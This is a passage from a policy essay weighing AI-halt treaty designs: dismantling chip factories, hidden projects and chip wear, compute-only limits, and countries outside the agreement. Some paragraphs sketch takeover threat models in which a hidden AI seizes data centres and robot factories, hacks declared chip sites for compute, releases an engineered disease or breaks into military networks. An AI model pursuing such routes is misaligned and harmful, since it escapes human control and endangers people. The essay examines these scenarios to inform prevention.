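Dismantling chips makes an open breach slower, but it also makes any chips kept in secret more valuable. Schelling and Halperin made the same argument about hidden warheads. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A. They would be one in 2,000 of the 200 million H100e in the scenario at the start of 2029, and a smaller share every year afterwards. If everybody else had given up their chips, the same 100,000 might be the largest AI cluster in the world.

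Kokotajlo imagines the year 2040, a decade after the chip industry closed. The economy has recovered, but negotiations over how to restart AI safely have stalled. A hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. It would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. He doesn't consider the objection decisive and thinks dismantling might be at least as good as Plan A.

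The reader who proposed dismantling replied, among other things, that most chips break after about five years of use. If a fifth failed every year, about 10,700 of the 100,000 would be left after ten years. That loss would roughly cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency, but not a hundredfold one. If only a tenth failed each year, about 35,000 would be left, and even a tenfold gain would leave the project with more effective compute than it started with. The staff could also keep some chips switched off as spares. Wear would therefore seriously handicap the project, but it wouldn't guarantee that the project fails.

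Dismantling chip factories makes wear a more reliable constraint on hidden projects, because smugglers can't divert new chips to replace the ones that wear out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still let companies replace old chips and add some new ones. The treaty's council could limit annual production, but inspectors would have to prevent even small diversions.

The reader also put the chance that spies would find the project above 70 per cent. Over ten years, that is about 11 per cent a year, close to the 13 per cent estimated from chip smuggling. The estimate is believable, but it leaves up to a 30 per cent chance that a project stays hidden long enough to matter. Those odds might tempt a reckless government when the prize is this large.

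The threat of discovery would be a stronger deterrent if governments had already destroyed their own chip factories, since a cheat could hardly doubt how seriously they took the danger. They would probably bomb a hidden site in a small country, but bombing one in China or the United States would risk nuclear war. Their resolve might also weaken by 2040, when the leaders in charge would not have taken part in the original decision.

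The reader's most interesting reply is that a secret AI would need robots, factories and drones to conquer anyone by ordinary means. In a world without advanced computing or robotics, other countries would notice their construction and could attack. Under Plan A, by contrast, the hidden AI could take over some of the enormous data centres and robot factories that already existed. This is a good reason to doubt that a secret AI could win through a slow military build-up, but it does little to rule out attacks that need hardly any industry, such as releasing an engineered disease or breaking into military networks. The reader also conceded that the argument would fail if a superintelligence could build an army of tiny machines in a basement.

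This defence is also weaker if the halt leaves the chips in place. Millions would still be running at declared sites, and a hidden AI that broke into their computers could suddenly have far more computing power than its makers had hidden. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping the connections between chips slow, so that the chips could run finished models but large training runs would be impractical. The sites would still need strong protection from hackers.

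Together, the replies make a successful hidden project look considerably less likely than Kokotajlo's story suggests. They are most convincing for a project that starts far from superintelligence. If a halt began when AI could already do most AI research, a hidden project might need only two or three years, too little time for many chips to fail or for spies to have a good chance of finding it.

### Restricting chips but not algorithms

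Governments could instead limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. Forethought prefers this as a first step. The main attraction is that officials can count chips and lock up machines, whereas restricting research requires them to judge whether a new idea is dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than the scenario's limits on algorithms.

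One supporter's guess that this would add 15 to 30 years depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would be 14 million times as efficient after 15 years, and a fixed stock of chips would hardly hold AI back. If the shortage cut the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, they would be about 50 times as efficient after 15 years and 2,600 times after 30. The slower rate is possible if Gundlach and colleagues are right that growing compute has driven most of the measured progress, but nobody has tested whether a shortage would slow research that much.

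This approach gives the permitted companies a better chance of staying ahead of a hidden project than a halt would. Suppose the leading company has two million H100e, a hidden project has 100,000, and neither gets more. Even if every new method leaks immediately, the company can train with 20 times as much compute, equivalent to almost three years of progress at the threefold rate. The gap would widen as the hidden project's chips failed, provided the company could replace its own.

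A surprise discovery by a hidden team would also matter less if researchers everywhere kept working, because they would probably have found the easier ideas already. Under a research ban, good ideas could remain undiscovered for years, and a hidden team that found several might get far ahead.

The disadvantage is that both sides keep moving toward dangerous AI. The hidden project can use discoveries made elsewhere, so it will probably reach it much sooner than under an effective research ban. Scher and colleagues reject limiting chips alone because algorithms might eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers. Such a limit could still be a sensible way to gain a decade, especially if governments can't agree on a workable definition of forbidden research.

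### States outside the agreement

A halt must also deal with countries that never sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These developers wouldn't need to hide, and a country that had signed could secretly send them work.

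Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would attract other countries by offering access to its computing power, technical help and help with monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the machines for making them, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest. Researchers who stayed could get funding for safer work. If a country still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

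Chip controls are the strongest part of this plan. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperate, no one else could soon make competitive chips. Taiwan's status need not prevent its cooperation, since it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips already in other countries are a bigger difficulty. Forethought's figures imply that countries other than the United States and China hold about 12 per cent of the world's compute before the deal in Plan A. Twelve per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2.4 million H100e, more than most estimates of what China could hide. MIRI therefore considers it vital to bring the countries with the most chips into the agreement. Many of them depend on trade with the United States or China, so pressure from either would probably work on most.

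Criminal groups might try to buy chips too. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post suggested that a Latin American drug cartel could collect unwanted chips and hire unemployed researchers. Scher replied that owners could still make money by running existing models, so there would be no flood of unwanted chips, and that few people have the necessary skills. A cartel with a few thousand chips would also struggle to do work that occupies some of the world's largest companies. But this becomes less reassuring as better methods reduce the number of chips and people required.

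Nuclear non-proliferation has a mixed record. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them despite severe sanctions. MIRI wants at least as many countries to join its agreement as joined that treaty. But by MIRI's account of the danger, an AI agreement would have to work much better than the treaty, because it would fail if even one country built an uncontrollable superintelligence. Countries outside the coalition could eventually make up for their lack of chips through research, although MIRI expects this to take a country with little compute many years.
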